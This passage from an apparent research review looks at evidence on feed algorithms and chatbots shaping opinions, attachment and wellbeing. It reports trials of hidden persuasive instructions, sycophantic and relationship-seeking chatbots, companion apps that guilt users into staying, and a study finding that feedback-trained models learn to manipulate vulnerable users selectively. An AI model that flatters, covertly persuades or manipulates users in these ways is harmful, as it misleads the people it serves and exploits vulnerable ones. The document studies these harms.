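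The two effects are similar in size, even though exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by only 23% in the other. Adding a few hostile posts may have as much effect as removing many, but more likely the estimates are too imprecise to show how the effect grows with exposure. The experiments show what a ranking algorithm could do to its users, but not what X's own algorithm does, because both groups' feeds started from its ranking.

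Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm itself. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure what happens when people start using the algorithm as well as when they stop. The figures are intention-to-treat effects in percentage points:

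| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A smaller sample can't explain the lack of significant "off" effects, since that comparison included about 3,800 people and the "on" comparison only about 1,200. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). It had no effect on which party people identified with or how they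 felt about the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from 27% to 11%. Users who were new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched, so turning the algorithm off would not have restored their old feeds.

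The asymmetry may also arise because people who actively choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default, and may react differently to the same posts. Those who chose it were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that personality or other unmeasured traits could contribute. Their own explanation is more convincing because the data on followed accounts support it, although nobody knows how much of the asymmetry it accounts for.

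Shifts of around five points are far larger than the 0.13 points that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact late in a general election. However, the shifts concern opinions on current issues, which move more easily than votes. They also seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and they come from one platform in one year. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, so the tilt may be unintended. In that case, the AI Act's high-risk entry on elections does not cover the feed.

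The longest of these experiments found the smallest effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms. The alternatives ran on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, for six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that supporters of both parties would probably value. Another added reliable news.

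On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, which is about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. Their full index of polarisation, which also covers willingness to be friends with the other side's supporters, moved by 0.027 SD, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The comparison in years makes the effect of feeds look much larger than the percentile shift does. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

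With the alternative algorithms, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. A less divisive feed therefore need not conflict with the company's business, at least on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mostly when the algorithm added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

### Wellbeing and self-control

The ranking itself seems to matter little for wellbeing. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiments, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

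Leaving a platform altogether has a small benefit. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two experiments with more than 35,000 users before the 2020 election. The researchers paid a random minority to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and paid everyone else to do so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved more in the six-week group than in the one-week group, by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The larger improvement would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

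Even these effects are uncertain. Reason magazine (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that the Instagram effect came from women under 25 and the Facebook effect from people over 35. If so, these groups benefited more than the average user, but researchers who look at many subgroups will find some differences by chance. Deactivation removes friends' messages and adverts as well as the ranked feed, so it can't show which of them affected people's mood.

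The participants in all of these experiments were adults, so the results provide little evidence about the effects on teenagers, who are the focus of many lawsuits against social media companies.

Measuring average mood also misses another harm, the time that people wish they had spent on something else. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure this in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They temporarily paid people to use social media less, and use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time, which substantially reduced use. This suggests a self-control problem, because someone with perfect self-control would not need a limit. They fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

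For someone who spends an hour a day on social media, 31% is about 19 minutes. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it covers everything in the apps, including messages from friends and notifications. But ranking probably accounts for part of it, since people used X more when Gauthier and colleagues switched its algorithm on, and used Facebook and Instagram much less when Guess and colleagues switched theirs off. The users themselves would count this time as a loss, and the effect is much larger than any these experiments found on mood or politics.

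### Why null and positive results can both be right

What the researchers changed seems to matter more than how long the treatment lasted. Three months without the algorithm had no measurable effect on Facebook, while one week of reranking had an effect on X. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the most hostile political posts from X feeds and left the rest alone. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content, which might soften people's views of their opponents, but it also increased political and untrustworthy content, which might harden them.

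If Gauthier and colleagues are right, it also matters whether people are switching the algorithm on or off. Participants in the 2020 chronological-feed experiment started on the default algorithm and kept the accounts they had followed while using it. Deactivation also cuts people off from those accounts, and leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In the 2020 deactivation experiments, self-reported support for Trump fell, though not by enough to meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Nobody has yet tested what happens when people switch Facebook's algorithm on for the first time, and it would be hard to find enough adults who have never used it.

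Some of the disagreement disappears when the studies are compared on the same outcomes. Both the 2020 studies and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed left affective polarisation unchanged. The effects that Gauthier and colleagues did find were on views of current events and policy priorities, which are less settled than party loyalty. Stable party loyalties therefore do not show that a feed has no political influence.

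None of the experiments could detect effects that work through the whole network. Suppose politicians write angrier posts because engagement ranking rewards anger, and this makes the average user 5 degrees colder towards the other party. Suppose also that the ranking picks out the angriest posts for each user, which adds another 2 degrees. Someone who switches to a chronological feed escapes only the 2 degrees, because the politicians they follow still write angrier posts. The experiment would measure an effect of 2 degrees when the true effect of engagement ranking was 7.

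These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the algorithm for everyone would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because less polarised users share less polarising posts. They also could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Their reasoning is plausible, but the effect on the whole network could be smaller than expected, for example if politicians found other ways to reward anger. The existing experiments are therefore good evidence of what one person gains by changing their own feed, but much weaker evidence of what a regulator would achieve by changing everyone's.

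Measuring the effect on a whole network would probably require a platform to change the feed for entire communities, such as randomly chosen cities, and then keep the new feed unchanged long enough for posters to adapt. Only the platforms could run such a test. They can also change their algorithms during someone else's experiment without announcing it, as Meta did in 2020. Bagchi and colleagues hope that laws such as the Digital Services Act will give independent researchers the access they need, and want platforms to consistently disclose major changes to their algorithms.

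## Trials of chatbots in everyday use

A chatbot, like a feed, can reach the same person every day, but the user mostly chooses the topic. This limits political persuasion because few people bring up politics, but a chatbot can be friendly or flattering in a conversation about anything. In trials lasting days or weeks, political arguments hidden in everyday conversations barely changed people's opinions, while friendly and flattering chatbots changed how attached people felt and whom they wanted to ask for advice. Those changes were also modest, and none of the trials showed serious harm to wellbeing.

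### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company discreetly did something similar by changing the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation.

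They built their own AI assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. For four weeks these people got used to the assistant and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

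- 1,422 people had a "stealth" assistant, with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on whatever subjects they liked.

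The researchers chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and bills. At most once per conversation, the assistant could add a sentence or two for or against UBI, for example when someone asked for help with a budget. The addition had to be "a natural continuation, not a lecture". A second AI model checked these additions, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that looked forced.

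| | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a three-question index of UBI opinion | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a yes-or-no item, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. For the yes-or-no item, the researchers counted support for a UBI of $1,500 a month as a vote for it in a referendum, and neutral answers as votes against.

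The stealth effect on the index is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests for movement only in the predicted direction. The effect is 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the same as the average effect of one campaign advert on opinion of a candidate in Coppock and colleagues' experiments. Seven weekly surveys during the trial detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

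The estimate of one percentage point is very uncertain. Its interval includes zero, but it also includes 3.7 points, which is more than the average effect Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in referendums. The index is more precise and gives better evidence that the effect was small.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

In most conversations the assistant had no opportunity to persuade. Participants in the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. Forty per cent of the group never saw a mention, and that share would have been higher without changes made during the trial. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen a mention, the researchers added an economics story to everybody's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching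 the same share of people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

The arguments also had little effect on the people who saw them. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.136) among those the assistant reached. They divided the average effect by 0.51 because being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This estimate is about twice the average effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

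The stealth mentions were also short. The sentences naming UBI had a median length of 54 words in total per stealth conversation, against 212 in the overt one. At about two mentions per person, each person received roughly 120 words on UBI over eight weeks of stealth, fewer than in the single overt conversation. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what eight weeks of sustained argument would do. But the low word count can't fully explain the stealth result, because if opinions moved in proportion to words, 120 words would have produced an effect of about 0.2 SD.

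Forgetting may explain some of the rest. The survey came minutes after the overt conversation but up to eight weeks after a stealth one. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a suitable opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. These people differ from the others in how they used the assistant, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, people predicted from their earlier conversations to have many openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those predicted to have few, but were no more persuaded.

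An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the problem. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to stress its benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD, too small to detect, by the final survey. Hidden instructions can therefore work reasonably well once people are already discussing the subject, which they seldom were in the main trial.

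### What a determined company might achieve

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies. Their evidence supports this conclusion well for a company that wants to stay hidden and push one policy, but less well for a company willing to take more risks.

The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and used no model trained to persuade, although Hackenburg and colleagues had shown that such training makes models more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. A company could also choose slanted sources for its chatbot, which this trial did not test.

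Other features of the trial probably made persuasion easier than usual. Participants had a financial reason to keep chatting, the home page nudged them towards economics, and people are unusually open to argument on the issue tested. A chatbot would have fewer openings to argue about abortion or immigration, and users' opinions would be firmer. A company could instead try to push its users generally to the left or right, but the slant would then appear in answers on many subjects, where outsiders could look for it.

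On five-point scales, people in the stealth group agreed more strongly than those with the ordinary assistant that their assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it (by 0.13) or to keep using it (by 0.14). The researchers argue that a company offering such an assistant would risk losing customers.

That deterrent looks fairly weak. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages, though the payments gave them a reason to stay. Noticing persuasion does not make people immune to it either. The overt chatbot changed participants' minds even though they rated it as far more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group's harmless chat.

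### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

If hidden persuasion depends on political topics coming up in conversation, it matters how often they do. On Velez and colleagues' platform, about 0.7% of conversations during the trial concerned the 2026 midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion.

The best figures for a commercial chatbot come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data published on the Free Systems blog, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to other states.

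Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covered Election Day itself. Together they show a steep rise:

| Subject of the conversation | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |

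In September, only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, and this was still true around Election Day.

Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade voters. They add that people who raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. The Election Day figures weaken this argument somewhat. Election conversations became about ten times as common just when many people were choosing. Some people asked Claude to help them weigh the options or decide, and this was much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know little about these contests, and Kalla and Broockman found campaign contact more effective in referendums than in general elections.

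The share of conversations about an election can also understate how many people have them. People in the stealth group averaged 65 conversations in eight weeks. If 0.51% were about the election, there would be about one election conversation for every three people. Some people would have several and others none, but many more than one person in 200 would have at least one.

The evidence suggests that if a company slanted its chatbot's answers in the last days of a campaign, the social media test might predict the effect better than the UBI trial, because voters would have raised the subject themselves. A voter who asks one question about a judge would still get a shorter exposure than the participants did. The evidence doesn't show that Claude slants its answers, and none of these studies measured how slanted answers affect votes.

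### Loneliness and heavy use

Researchers who study emotional dependence don't lack opportunities to observe it, because any conversation can create or deepen an attachment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025), reports that each participant received $100.

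The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Surveys measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures. This is the trial's most quoted result, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other.

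The randomised comparisons found much less. In the first version of the paper, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, by about 0.1 points or less on four- or five-point scales, but only after an adjustment for time spent. That adjustment is questionable because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a later paper that reviews this research, summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, which is the safer conclusion.

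The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied users of the companion service Character.AI, who are much closer to the group that worries critics, and linked sustained companionship use to lower wellbeing a year later. But only 439 of the 1,182 people surveyed at the start answered again. The study was also not randomised, so the link may exist because unhappy people were more likely to keep using their companions.

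### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Stronger evidence comes from a trial by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled how friendly a chatbot was and then followed its users for a month.

The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in fixed amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. Unlike a written instruction, this "steering vector" is hard for a user to override.

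The trial's 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates. The effects below are in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with cold ones | Emotional topics compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
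| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

For three of the four outcomes, the topic mattered more than the chatbot's manner. A company that made its chatbot more businesslike might therefore prevent only part of the attachment. (The result for reliance is less surprising than the others, since the measure includes acting on the chatbot's advice, and a debate about policy offers less to act on.)

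Users of the friendly versions also felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Yet people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of participants showed that pattern, and the researchers estimate that friendly versions produced one extra case for every 23 users. For a friendly chatbot combined with emotional topics, they estimate one extra case for every 11.

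The researchers classified these cases by the direction in which people's ratings moved over four weeks, not by diagnosing addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and it is fairly normal to miss something that is about to end. Participants could also choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye, and 44% did.

Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects on attachment, and the friendliest version put people off. This is still a concern because, when Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was already a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama model to the version with the strongest effects.

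A month of using a friendly chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. But compared with people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the politics group was better off. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, though they had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

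Everyone in the trial knew they were talking to an AI, so the periodic reminders that the European Commission expects from companion apps would probably not be enough to prevent attachment.

### Advice and memory

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, and companies are making chatbots remember more about their users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether this makes the advice more influential. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another group's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them.

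Personalisation mostly made little difference, as in the research on political messages. Feelings of closeness grew daily at about the same rate in all three groups. At first, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for an unfamiliar chatbot to know so much about them. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group.

After five days, two of the groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before. The group whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot that draws on a file of facts feels more like a machine and is therefore a poorer substitute for a person.

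The daily changes are weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how answers would have changed if people had spent the five days discussing relationships with someone else or only filling in the survey. Still, its results make it hard to attribute most of the changes to personalisation.

### Flattering advice

Chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. This can influence people by strengthening whatever they already think, even if the chatbot has no aim of its own.

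*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot and people who used a less agreeable one. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced on a rating scale that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

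Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The chatbot agreed with participants in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged those in the third. A fourth group had no chatbot.

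By the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, their preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they spent no less time with other people and their mood was no worse.

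Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot understands people effortlessly, their friends seem like hard work by comparison. Their data fit this explanation. The group using the sycophantic chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and the smaller gap between the two statistically accounted for about 40% of the fall in satisfaction.

The effect in the trial is probably larger than a change to an ordinary product would produce. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, and they used a second AI step to strip affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made it less agreeable than most assistants. They also used a 2024 version of GPT-4o throughout, and newer models may flatter people more or less.

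In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and picked one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They did not rate its advice as more useful. A company that trains its chatbot on what users prefer in short tests would tend to make it more flattering, even if no one intended to manipulate users. The chatbot would probably become friendlier too, since Kirk and colleagues found that friendly versions had their greatest advantage in the first session.

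### Whether repetition matters more for attachment than for opinion

Repeated use seems to matter more for attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' parallel study, a month of conversations with a friendly chatbot raised people's wish for AI companionship by nearly 6 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The gap in reliance between emotional and political topics grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. By contrast, the UBI trial showed no build-up over eight weeks.

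The comparison is uneven, though, because a friendly chatbot is friendly in every conversation, while the stealth assistant mentioned UBI in about one in thirty. The UBI trial was a realistic test of hidden persuasion, but it did little to test the effect of repetition.

One result suggests that repeated conversations can change opinions too, if each one bears on them. After a month, users of the friendly chatbot rated their belief that AI systems are actually conscious about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than users of the cold versions did. After a single conversation, the difference was less than 1 point and could easily have been due to chance. The friendly chatbot had behaved day after day as if it had feelings, but nobody had instructed it to argue that AI is conscious.

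Flattery seems to follow a different pattern. Cheng and colleagues found effects after one conversation, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants shifted early towards asking the chatbot for advice and continued to do so. Only their feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing over the three weeks. The trial was too short to show whether their small loss of satisfaction with other people would grow, level off or fade over years of use.

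It is also unclear whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. In the UBI trial, the stealth effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had used the assistant for a month, mainly for practical tasks. None of these trials tested what happens when a chatbot that someone regards as a friend starts arguing for a policy or recommending a product.

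## Audits, usage records and court cases on severe harm

Trials of chatbots have found no serious harm to wellbeing on average, but none was large enough to rule out serious harm to a few users. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in a thousand suicidal and has no effect on anyone else. A trial of 1,000 people would include about one such user. Even if that person's wellbeing fell by 50 points on a 100-point scale, the group's average would fall by only 0.05 points, which is far too little to detect. With 100 million users, the same chatbot would endanger 100,000 people.

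Evidence on rare harms comes mostly from audits, companies' own records and lawsuits. These sources are better than controlled trials for finding serious cases, but they usually lack a comparison group, so they seldom show how many of those cases would have happened anyway.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. An app that earns money from adverts or subscriptions has a reason to delay the user at this point.

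The researchers audited six popular apps to find out whether their chatbots manipulate users who try to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a message saying it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or role-played holding them back.

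| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives this figure for all 1,200 goodbyes, but the share is 31% when Flourish is included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About one in twenty replies from the five apps used the language of physical restraint.

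The audit doesn't show why the chatbots behave this way. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its clean record suggests that a company's aims matter, though it is only one app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, which may be possessive because some users enjoy that. In that case, the AI Act's ban on manipulation might not apply, because the tactic could have emerged without anyone at the company designing it, as can happen with a video feed.

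De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

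| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

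The hint kept people longest and did not make them want to quit the app. Companies therefore have the same incentive to use it as they have to use mild dark patterns in shops.

In a further experiment, the hint made people more curious but did not change their enjoyment, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one. When the researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, three-quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite to the chatbot.

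An extra 82 seconds is not a severe harm, and people naturally reply when a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell them. The experiment covered a single goodbye to a chatbot that participants had just started using. Nobody has measured the effect of hundreds of such messages on someone who regards the chatbot as a partner, or on a teenager trying to sleep.

### ChatGPT users who show signs of distress

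The best-known figures on users in distress cover ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the share of weekly users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. City AM's *ChatGPT* converted one of these shares into 560,000 people, which implies about 800 million weekly users at the time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new shares. The last column below assumes the shares have not changed.

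| Warning sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together. The yearly number of people affected is probably much larger than the weekly figure, because different people are in crisis in different weeks.

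OpenAI also warned that its detection system produces false positives, as tests for rare diseases do. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and that a system flags 90% of them and 0.06% of everyone else. It will flag 900 people who are planning suicide and about 600 who are not. Together they make up 0.15% of users, the share OpenAI reported, but two in five of them were flagged wrongly. These error rates are invented, and the real ones could make the published shares too high or too low.

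None of the figures measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to it because it is available in the middle of the night, and a good reply may help. The rate of bad replies matters more, but OpenAI published only relative changes in it. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If one in ten replies about suicide was bad before the update, about one in 29 would still be bad after it.

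OpenAI's tests also show how much a developer can change a model's behavior. On deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the previous version of GPT-5 scored 50% in OpenAI's automated evaluation, and the new version scored 97%. OpenAI chose the test and the standard. Outside clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired replies in such conversations.

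Families and users have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on mental health, and by February 2026 a court had coordinated some of these cases into one California proceeding. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, saying initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Most of the people in OpenAI's figures were probably distressed before they opened ChatGPT, but a chatbot can make their distress worse by agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Users posted screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

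OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, as well as flatter them. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the model scored well and users in a trial release seemed to like it. The company later said this decision was wrong.

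OpenAI has since reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the April update harmed, if any. The episode is better evidence that a company can miss sycophancy if its tests rely on users' approval than that the update harmed people.

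### How approval training could single out vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Such selective manipulation would be much harder to notice than flattery directed at every user.

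The model can do this without a plan, because training makes a reply more likely if users approved of similar replies in similar conversations. If vulnerable users write in recognisable ways, the model can learn to reply differently in conversations with those patterns.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and 20 of them are vulnerable. Among ordinary users, 70% approve of an honest reply and 40% of a manipulative one. Among vulnerable users, 50% approve of an honest reply and 90% of a manipulative one. With these invented rates, the approvals add up as follows:

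| What the chatbot does | From 980 ordinary users | From 20 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 686 | 10 | 696 |
| Manipulates everyone | 392 | 18 | 410 |
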